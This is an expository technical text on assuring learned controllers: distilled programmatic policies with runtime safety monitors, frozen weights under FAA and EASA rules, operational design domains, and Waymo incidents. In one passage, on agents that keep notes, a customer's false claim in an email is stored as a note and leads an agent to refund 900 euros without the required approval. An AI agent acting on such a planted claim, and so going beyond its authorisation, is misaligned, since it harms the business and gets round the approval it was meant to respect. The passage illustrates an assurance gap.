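where e is a target minus the engine speed. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If the car is in the middle and its engine speed has been steady at 0.40, then e is 0.04 and the program outputs about 0.16. It uses only two of the 29 sensors.

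The program was slower than the network. It took 62 seconds per lap on the easier track, compared with the network's 54, and 159 seconds on the harder one, compared with the network's 110. Without a network to copy, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track and none that could finish the harder one. When the search didn't add the program's own states to the data, it found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

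On four tracks not used to train either one, the network crashed every time and the program finished every time. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, a 2025 paper that revisits this racing task, argues that such tests understate how well programs generalise. Some of the difference in results may come from the program driving more slowly.

Verma and colleagues proved that the program's acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps if the engine speed has barely changed. They also proved limits on the program's outputs, but these were useless because the simulator already imposes tighter ones. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require equations for the car and the road.

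### Finding a program together with its proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, include such equations from the start. Their method looks for a program that imitates the network and for a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E is zero or less in every starting state.
- E is positive in every unsafe state.
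- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

A system that starts with E at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For example, suppose a program halves a cart's distance x from the centre at every step. The cart starts within 1 metre of the centre and is unsafe at 2 metres or more. The function E = x² − 1 meets all three conditions, because it is at most 0 at the start, at least 3 where the cart is unsafe, and never increases when x is halved.

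If the solver can't find a suitable E for all starting states, the method tries a smaller region around one of them, then looks for another program to cover the rest. It joins the results with if-then conditions. A pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright needed three such branches, each a linear formula in the angle and its rate of change. The method may run forever, but it succeeded on all 15 control tasks the group tried, which had 2 to 18 variables. The slowest took about 20 minutes.

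Zhu's group kept the network in control and added a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system and steps in when a stated condition is violated. The monitor predicts the next state, and if E would be positive there, the program acts instead of the network. In 8 of the 15 tasks, the network alone broke the safety rule at least once in 1,000 simulated runs. With the monitor, it never did. The monitor increased running time by 2% to 21%.

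The guarantee covers the program and the network together, because the monitor blocks any unsafe action the network proposes. Zhu and colleagues stress that a proof about the program does not carry over to the network itself. Installing only the program would be simpler, but it performed worse on every task. In one driving task, it took an average of 514 steps to reach a steady state, compared with 146 for the monitored network.

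### Training the tree directly

Training a network first can help when a program or tree is hard to train directly. For a pendulum with a weak motor, Zhu's group could not get a safe linear program by direct training, but quickly got one by copying a network. Trees are difficult to train directly because each question has a yes-or-no answer, so a slight change to a threshold usually changes nothing and gives no indication of which way to move it.

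Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) get around this with a method called SYMPOL, described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. SYMPOL computes a smooth version of each yes-or-no answer in the tree. It rounds the answer when the tree acts, but ignores the rounding when it adjusts the thresholds. A network helps estimate rewards during training, and developers can discard it afterwards. The policy is an ordinary tree throughout, so it loses nothing in a final conversion. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

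| Task | Network | Tree copied from the network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −75 | −80 |
| Driving up a hill | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −150 | −57 |

Across all the tasks in the study, the directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes and the copies averaged 292. The copies came from a simplified version of VIPER, which Marton and colleagues found to perform about as well as the original for small trees. Both kinds of tree still clearly fail on the lunar lander. Its controls depend on combinations of position, speed and angle, and a tree approximates these badly because it compares one number at a time with a threshold.

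Reading one small tree also exposed a flaw in what it had learned. In a grid world with a goal and some lava, the tree reached the goal every time, but its questions showed that it only followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, as did the networks. After they retrained it with the goal and lava in random positions, the new tree found the goal.

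Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPOT* that copying can also waste a small tree's few questions on details of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the reward. Their method uses branch and bound to search for good trees with at most three questions on any path, given a complete model of the task. For a tiger chasing an antelope on a 5-by-5 grid, eight rules cover all 625 states. Within an hour, the method beat an earlier exact method on five of nine problems and did worse on four. The largest problem had about 8,000 states, far fewer than the millions of points in the ACAS Xu table.

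### Policies that language models write as code

Language models can write a policy without a network to copy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a Python function that chooses an action for each state, a simulator tests it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *Code to Control* (2026) reports that on the Atari games Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, its programs beat networks trained for 20 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

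Language models are less suited to choosing numbers such as the 48.79 in the racing program. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), earlier methods had the model generate these numbers without tuning them, which often produced poor controllers. That paper adds a numerical search to tune the numbers, and *Code to Control* does the same for tasks with continuous actions.

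Not all code is analyzable, though. The policies in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* can call a path-finding routine, and Python allows unbounded loops and recursion, so Rice's theorem applies again. Developers could make the model write in a small restricted language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that the difficulty of getting programs to obey such a language remains a core limitation of one method that tries this. A tool can easily reject programs that break the language's rules, so these failures waste attempts but don't let an uncheckable program through.

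### Camera images and equations for the environment

Bastani's group extracted the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs for VIPER's Pong tree, because a tree that tested one pixel at a time would be enormous. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on games assumes a neural network that picks out the objects. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes using models trained on both images and text to supply meaningful inputs. When a network supplies the inputs, any proof about the tree takes that network's output as given. If the network reports the ball in the wrong place, the tree can do exactly what the proof guarantees and still miss the ball.

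Bastani's group consider it reasonable to require named quantities as inputs in safety-critical systems, since most proofs need equations in those quantities anyway. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* objects that even with such inputs, nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree by hand, which is surely true of a tree with 769 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) tries to make such trees readable by cutting branches after they are built.

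The equations are harder to replace. Zhu's method allows for bounded disturbances, such as an unknown curve in the road, and can produce a new program when conditions change. After the researchers lengthened the cart's pole by 15 centimetres, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, and a new monitor prevented all three failures without the network being retrained. But the method still requires someone to know the new length. In Zhu's self-driving task, one car must stay out of the canals on either side of a road, and nobody has comparable equations for pedestrians.

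## Frozen weights and the ban on learning in service

When Zhu's group lengthened the cart's pole, the old network began to fail because its weights still suited the shorter pole. A network that kept learning after delivery might have adjusted by itself, but aviation regulators don't accept learning in service yet. They want engineers to freeze the weights before deployment so that they do not change in service.

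The closest parallel in software is a ban on self-modifying code, which overwrites its own instructions as it runs. The static analyzer Astrée analyzes a flight-control program before the aircraft takes off. If the program could rewrite itself in flight, the proof might no longer apply to the code that is running.

Learning in service can invalidate a proof even when a controller has only one weight. Suppose a controller multiplies a reading x, between 0 and 1, by a weight of 0.9, and its output must never exceed 1. The proof is trivial, because the largest possible output is 0.9. Now suppose the controller corrects itself in service by adding a tenth of the error, times x, to the weight. If a faulty sensor reports just once, at x = 1, that the right output was 2, the error is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the weight rises to 1.01. The output can then exceed 1, so the proof no longer holds.

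### Learning, updating and randomness

People often confuse learning in service with updates and with random variation. In an update, engineers retrain a network on the ground, assess the result and install it in place of the old one. The weights of both versions stay frozen in service. Random variation can also occur without learning. A language model usually picks each token by chance from several likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently twice with the same weights. The controller above learns without any randomness.

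Chance plays a part in training a network like those in ACAS Xu, for example in the starting weights, but it has no role once the weights are frozen. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable, which is right for such a network. Even specialists blur this point, as when EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group on AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

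Frozen weights can still give slightly different outputs on a different processor because of rounding. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore requires applicants to document all conversions between the training computer and the aircraft's computer and show that none of them makes the network worse. If the hardware changes later, applicants have to work out which of their evidence still holds.

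### What aviation regulators accept

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer may use data collected in flight to train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, although engineers will need new methods to show that these systems comply. It treats learning systems as a research topic. Nobody can assess every version of a system that keeps changing, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

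Aviation assigns assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only where no part of the learned component is at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it would accept only level D. It set these limits because of a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet the hardest requirements, such as a limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the training must take place offline.

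EASA has proposed a formal rule, but it is not yet in force. The agency published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Learning must happen offline, and new versions must go through a controlled, documented change process. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

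In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the additions, along with symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. A reinforcement-learning policy can do all its learning in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, so this addition doesn't mean that EASA is about to allow learning in service. The announcement doesn't mention systems that learn in service.

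The industry's own standard, which EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing together as ED-324 and ARP6983, sets similar limits. Its first issue covers only supervised offline learning at level C or below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. For ground systems such as air traffic control, which have separate scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit.

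The standard has not been published. The first SAE ballot received about 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from June to the end of 2026. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have an option between freezing a system and letting it learn freely. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

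The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover training it to look for tumours.

The approval is only as reliable as the tests in the plan. If children make up 5% of the fracture cases, the share of fractures found can rise from 92% to 93% overall while falling from 90% to 80% for children. The new version would pass unless the plan set a separate threshold for children.

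The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment (a check that they meet the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act therefore allows planned learning in service, which EASA's proposal for aviation, written in response to the Act, currently does not.

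### What freezing makes possible

Katz's group needed about ten days of computing to check the ACAS Xu networks. If those networks had adjusted their weights once a second, as often as they give an advisory, they would have changed about 864,000 times before the check finished. If a hundred aircraft each learned from their own flights, they would soon carry a hundred different networks, and engineers would need evidence for each one.

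With frozen weights, everyone can examine the same network. A maintenance team can compare the file on the aircraft with the approved one. EASA wants learned systems to record data for accident investigators, who can then feed the recorded inputs to an identical copy of the network and see what it did. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the trained network itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input is disturbed. These measurements may be wrong if the weights change.

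Freezing a network's weights doesn't make it any easier to analyse. The network has just as many unstable neurons as before, and today's verifiers can no more handle a frozen language model than one still in training. Freezing only ensures that an analysis result, if someone can find one, stays true, whereas banning recursion makes stack use easy to determine.

Some guarantees don't need frozen weights. The weights of a learning system are part of its memory, so an analyst has to consider every setting they could reach in service. This is infeasible for most questions about a large network, but networks built to be monotone or Lipschitz-bounded stay that way at every setting their form allows. They could keep learning as long as each adjustment respected the same constraints. In the one-weight example, resetting the weight to 1 whenever it rose above 1 would be enough. Zhu's runtime monitor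 checks each proposed action and doesn't depend on the weights, so it would also work with a network that kept learning.

This is the kind of assurance the FAA means when it says a learning system must build safety assurance into its operating environment or its learning process. But it covers only the property in question. A network can stay monotone while learning to give useless answers, so an engineer who wanted to know its accuracy would have to measure it again after every change.

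### When the world changes

A frozen network can perform worse when conditions change, as the cart's did with the longer pole. The FAA expects developers to consider the whole range of conditions a learned system will meet in its lifetime. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle this through its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service, as it does for other equipment. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a system receives.

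After a problem is detected, the corrected version has to go through assurance before anyone can install it. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update a system, and wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the change. Such methods are harder to design for networks than for ordinary software. When a programmer corrects one function, a tool such as Astrée can often reuse its results for the rest of the program. Retraining usually shifts every weight a little, so a proof about the old network may not hold for the new one. Until the corrected version is approved, the faulty one may remain in service, or operators may have to do without the network's function.

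Whether this is worse than learning in service depends on how fast the world changes and how much harm a mistake could do. ACAS Xu has little to gain from learning in flight, because the physics of an aircraft encounter hardly changes from year to year and a mistake can cause a fatal collision. A spam filter that stayed the same for a year would be of little use, and its mistakes do little harm. The FAA mentions predictive maintenance as a use that could benefit from learning over time. There, software compares a component with a model of it and calls for repairs early.

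### Frozen models that learn from their context

Frozen weights mean much less for language models. A model's output depends on its weights and its context, the text it has in front of it, and the context can do some of the work that weights do in other systems. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (x, y), and the model has to predict y for a new x. A simplified attention layer with frozen weights could compute

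prediction = 0.2 · (the sum of x·y over all the pairs) · new x.

If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 + 8 = 10, and the layer predicts 0.2 · 10 · 3 = 6 for x = 3. If the pairs are (1, −2) and (2, −4), the same layer predicts −6. Suppose a network with a single weight, starting at 0, is trained for one step on the first set of pairs, with a step size of 0.2 and half the squared error as the loss. Its weight becomes 0.2 · 10 = 2, so it also predicts 6 for x = 3. The two calculations are identical, but only the training step changes a weight.

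What a model learns this way normally disappears with the context. Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, often keep it by writing notes for later. For example, an agent that handles refunds might need a manager's approval for any above 500 euros. If a customer claims by email on Monday that this rule no longer applies, the agent might write that down. On Tuesday, it could read the note and refund 900 euros to someone else without approval, even though its weights are identical on both days.

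The FAA's definitions don't settle how to classify an agent with notes. Its weights are static in operation, which suggests learned AI. But the roadmap also bases the distinction on whether an algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in its operating environment, and an agent with notes adapts. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the agent no longer behaved on Tuesday as it had when it was assessed on Monday morning. EASA's proposed rules don't cover generative AI yet, although Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency intends to extend them to cover it.

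Notes are inputs, so a proof for all inputs would cover every possible note. This works for ACAS Xu, which also has a memory, because its previous advisory affects the next one but there are only five advisories to cover. A note of 1,000 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nobody can prove much about a large language model for that many inputs, so the evidence comes from tests, and a new note can put the agent in a situation the testers never tried.

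For an agent, the developer would have to freeze more than the weights. It could also freeze the standing instructions and the tool versions, and either erase the agent's notes after each task or have a person review them as if they were software updates. Some tools are hard to freeze, since a website can change overnight. An agent that may also write and run its own programs comes close to being literally self-modifying code, because part of what runs did not exist when the system was assessed. Erasing the notes lets testers repeat a run from the same starting point, but an agent that spends a week on one task can still learn a great deal during that task.

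## Operational design domains as limits on the inputs

Developers can limit the inputs a network receives in service by specifying the conditions in which it has to work and keeping it out of all others. This is separate from freezing the network's weights, which doesn't limit its inputs. It doesn't require changing the network, and a proof or test only has to cover the specified conditions.

Programmers similarly use a precondition, a requirement that a function's inputs must meet before the function runs. For example, a square-root function may require x ≥ 0. Its author proves the result correct for every such x and guarantees nothing for negative x. The programmer who calls the function must make sure that x is never negative, and a tool can often check this. A developer who assumes dry roads can't control the weather, so they must also build the system to detect rain and respond safely.

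### One term with two meanings

A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an ODD can limit the weather, place and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

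A brief change in conditions doesn't necessarily count as leaving the ODD. Suppose a motorway system requires visible lane markings and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. If it can steer by its map and the car in front for a while, it may continue, and it has to hand over to the driver only if the markings stay faded for longer than that. The system itself determines when to hand over, so the boundary is less exact than x ≥ 0.

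EASA uses the term "ODD" differently. It calls the operating conditions for a whole aircraft system the operational domain (OD), and uses ODD for the more detailed conditions of the learned component inside it. For a camera system that finds runways, the OD might be daylight approaches to paved runways. The ODD might also specify how wide the runway appears in the picture and where the sun is. Engineers who had only the OD could collect thousands of daylight pictures without noticing that none had a low sun behind the runway.

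*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use the ranges in EASA's operational design domain to check whether their data are complete and representative. EASA also wants evidence that no critical gaps remain, but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say this is hard to provide with existing methods when there are many parameters. If engineers divide each parameter into ten ranges, five parameters give 100,000 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰, which is too many to collect even one example of each.

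### From a box to a convex hull

A verifier needs the ODD as a set X of inputs. Engineers commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and let every input vary freely between them, which gives a box. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk by Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace, explains that measurements on an aircraft often depend on one another, so the box contains combinations that never occur.

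Suppose a network takes the altitude h in kilometres and the outside temperature t in °C, computes t + 7h, and must never output more than 50. The recorded temperatures run from −5 to 35 at sea level and from −60 to −40 at 10 kilometres, and the ranges at altitudes in between fall between these two. The box allows any altitude from 0 to 10 with any temperature from −60 to 35, including 35 °C at 10 kilometres, which no aircraft will meet. A verifier working on the box will find a counterexample at that point, where the output is 105. The counterexample is no use for certification because the network doesn't have to work in those conditions.

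Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, the smallest convex region that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around pins. Here it has four corners and contains the points for which h lies between 0 and 10 and

−5 − 5.5h ≤ t ≤ 35 − 7.5h.

This region has less than a third of the box's area. A linear function is largest at a corner, and the outputs at the four corners are −5, 35, 10 and 30, so the output never exceeds 35. The property now holds, although the network hasn't changed. Leading verifiers can work with a convex hull directly, and Liu has tried the method on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

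The box is still a reasonable first attempt. If the proof succeeds there, it covers every combination of inputs within the recorded ranges, including combinations that cannot occur. If it fails, the cause may be only one of those impossible combinations, which would make the failure equivalent to one of Astrée's false alarms.

A convex hull can still be too large, because it contains every weighted average of recorded points. Air pressure falls with altitude along a curve, from about 1,013 hectopascals at sea level to 265 at 10 kilometres. Averaging those two points gives 639 hectopascals at 5 kilometres, where the real pressure is about 540. The hull can also be too small, since the aircraft in the example would be outside it on a runway at −15 °C, and the proof wouldn't apply.

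The method also works better for networks with few inputs. EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, and concluded that models with many inputs needed further research (EASA, *IPC Project ForMuLA*).

### Rain, dusk and pixels

Developers describe in words the operational design domain of a neural network that processes camera images. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a system for four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Nobody knows how to turn that description into a set of pixel values.

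The methods for numerical inputs don't help much with photographs. In a large collection of photographs, almost every pixel takes almost every value, so the box contains nearly all possible pictures, including pure static. The convex hull contains the average of any two photographs, which looks like a double exposure. A verifier would find counterexamples among pictures that no working camera takes. Each small box used for local robustness surrounds a real photograph, but it doesn't cover one taken a second later.

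One workaround is to write a program that draws the road from a few numbers, such as the amount of rain and the height of the sun. A verifier can then treat the drawing program and the network as one function of those numbers, so the domain is again a box, with a range for each number. But the proof holds only for images the program draws, and real rain may look different.

### Detecting the exit

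The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that a vehicle is safe within its stated conditions, and that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to narrow the conditions further.

Ordinary code can check conditions that a sensor or a clock measures. It can compare the vehicle's position with a map or its speed with a limit, and it can check whether readings satisfy the inequalities that define a convex hull. A reading of 35 °C at an altitude of 10 kilometres would fail the convex hull check, probably because the thermometer was broken.

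Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector for conditions that no sensor measures directly. This program scores how much an input differs from the training data. It may compute the score from the network's confidence in its answer, or from the distance between the network's internal values for the input and those for the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

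Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, and then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. This is convenient for comparing detectors but unsuitable for a car, because at ten pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. A rate of one in a million would reduce that to about one every 28 hours, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar pictures. The detector also measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it may flag a strange but harmless billboard and pass an ordinary-looking scene that the network misjudges.

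### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked some of the streets. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the taxis were crowding the junction outside his home.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of a power outage. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Waymo eventually paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

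As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer five requests a minute. In a small power cut, the cars send three a minute, and no car waits long. In a large one, they send nine a minute, so the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 24 minutes for an answer.

Each car was probably inside its domain, since it was designed to handle dark traffic lights. The cars failed because too many of them needed help at once, and that limit applies to the whole fleet. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that when cars block one another, clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. If cars depend on remote help, their domain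 should include a working connection and enough staff to answer.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. By December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

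According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from an August 2025 software release. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a correction by 17 November and then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

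The incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes clear weather, daylight and a dry road. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

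These cars failed inside their domain, since school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic and neither the weather nor the road was unusual. A precondition can't correct a fault that occurs when the precondition is met. In the January case, the car stopped and asked a human, as a system at the edge of its abilities should, but the human's answer was wrong.

Narrowing the domain could still have helped. Community Impact (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software corrections were sufficient. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had named.

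Later in 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Domains that widen and narrow

Driverless services have been growing quickly. Waymo's recalls covered 1,212 driving systems in May 2025, 3,067 in December and 3,791 in May 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to fleet size, because each recall covers particular software versions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that around the end of 2025 the company was preparing to enter Las Vegas, Detroit, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

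Each new city adds roads, weather and local habits to the domain, and the fleet encounters rare events more often as it drives more. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week. At that rate, something that happens once in ten million miles happens about every five weeks.

An operator can also shrink the domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed but didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. The cars now avoid fast roads at times and places where flooding is likely, while engineers work on a permanent correction. The school-bus correction took 18 days to reach every car after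 Waymo decided to install it. Narrowing the domain was faster because nobody had to change how the cars drive, but customers lose some service in bad weather.

### A domain for a model that accepts any text

The international standard for describing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, treats the ODD of a fully automated vehicle as unlimited because the vehicle can drive everywhere. A general-purpose language model similarly accepts any text, but nobody has shown that it works properly on every text.

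A company that uses the model for one purpose can set a narrower domain. For example, an airline that wants an assistant to rebook cancelled flights could replace free text with a form that has five menus of ten choices each, which allows 100,000 possible inputs. If the weights were frozen and the model didn't choose tokens randomly, the airline could run it on every input and check every answer, although a form that simple would hardly need a language model.

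If customers can write freely, the airline needs a filter to recognise which messages are about rebooking. The filter will usually be another learned model that makes the same two kinds of error as an out-of-distribution detector, and people can deliberately word messages to get past it. Some messages also combine rebooking with something else. If a customer wrote "My flight to Oslo was cancelled and I have chest pains", an assistant that only offered a later flight would fail badly.

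Even when the topic is restricted, there are far too many possible messages to check one by one, and nobody can define the set precisely enough for a verifier to use, just as nobody can for dry motorways. Testers can still use a domain described in words to decide what to try, and customers can use it to see what the developer has not tested.

Leaving the domain is often easier to handle in a conversation than on a road. A chat assistant can decline to answer or pass the customer to a person, whereas a car first has to find somewhere safe to stop. An agent that has cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one is more like the car, because stopping then leaves the customer without a seat.

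## Modular and end-to-end driving systems

Developers can also restrict how the parts of a system communicate. In a modular driving system, each part passes specified quantities to the next. One part might estimate from camera images that a car is 40 metres ahead and moving at 15 metres per second. A second part predicts where that car will go, and a third plans a path. Engineers fix the format of the data passed between parts, called the interface, so they can test each part separately. Developers of an end-to-end system instead train it as a whole, from sensor readings to a path or steering command, and training determines what information passes between its layers.

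### Designs between the two

Many systems fall between modular and end-to-end designs. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes one common design in which a shared network has separate outputs for finding objects, mapping lanes and planning. The paper's own system, UniAD, connects these tasks in sequence. It tracks objects, maps the road, predicts how other road users will move and which areas they will occupy, and then plans. Its parts pass each other learned vectors instead of bounding boxes, and the last stage of training adjusts all the parts together. People can still read out the objects and lanes that UniAD has found.

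An inspector learns less from this readout than from a modular interface. In a modular system, the planner gets no information about a car that the detector missed. UniAD's planner also receives learned features from the images, and Hu and colleagues describe a case where the planned path stayed reasonable even though the tracker had missed objects. This helps the car, but someone who checks the list of objects hasn't checked everything the planner used. Some concept-based image classifiers have the same weakness, because their labels can depend on more than the named concepts.

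The term "end-to-end" therefore covers networks that output only a path as well as those that expose much more. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes PlanT, which plans from a representation of individual objects, and VAD, which represents the scene with vectors.

### Testing the parts separately

If a car with a modular system hits a parked lorry, the log shows whether the detector missed the lorry, the predictor predicted that it would move, or the planner chose a bad path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists such fault tracing as an advantage of modules, along with being able to replace one without extensive changes to the others. The modules still affect one another. Waymo's trouble with school buses began when a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements.

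Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that modules can also save an enormous amount of data. Both worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. If a system fails once in a billion cases, testers need about a billion cases to see one failure. For an end-to-end system, they see no way round this. But suppose a modular car hits another vehicle only if three detectors all miss it, and each detector misses one vehicle in a million. If the errors are nearly independent (the paper allows a factor of 1.1 for each detector), the probability that all three miss the same vehicle is at most

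1.1³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

By the paper's formula, about 23 million error-free test cases would give 99% confidence that every detector is that good. Measuring the combined rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ cases. Adding a fourth detector would multiply the number of cases needed for direct measurement by about a million but hardly change the number needed to test the detectors separately, which is why the paper calls the difference exponential.

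The argument depends on the errors being nearly independent. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of vehicles in thick fog, which occurs in one case out of 10,000, and none otherwise. Each detector then misses one vehicle in a million overall. Independent detectors would both miss the same vehicle once in 10¹² cases, but these two do so once in 10⁸, or 10,000 times as often. Testing each detector alone would not reveal this correlation. To confirm that joint failures are as rare as 10⁻¹², engineers would need about as many cases as they would to test the whole system.

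Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a system almost never fails while all its modules work, and give a burst tyre as an example of such a failure. But a system with no module for flood water would also fail this way if it drove into a flood. Modular systems also require engineers to label examples for each module, whereas an end-to-end system can learn from recordings of human driving alone.

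Much of the saving comes from having several detectors, so the argument supports redundancy at least as much as it supports modularity. A developer could train two end-to-end networks on different sensors and stop the car whenever either one output a stop command. If their errors were nearly independent, their error rates could be multiplied in the same way.

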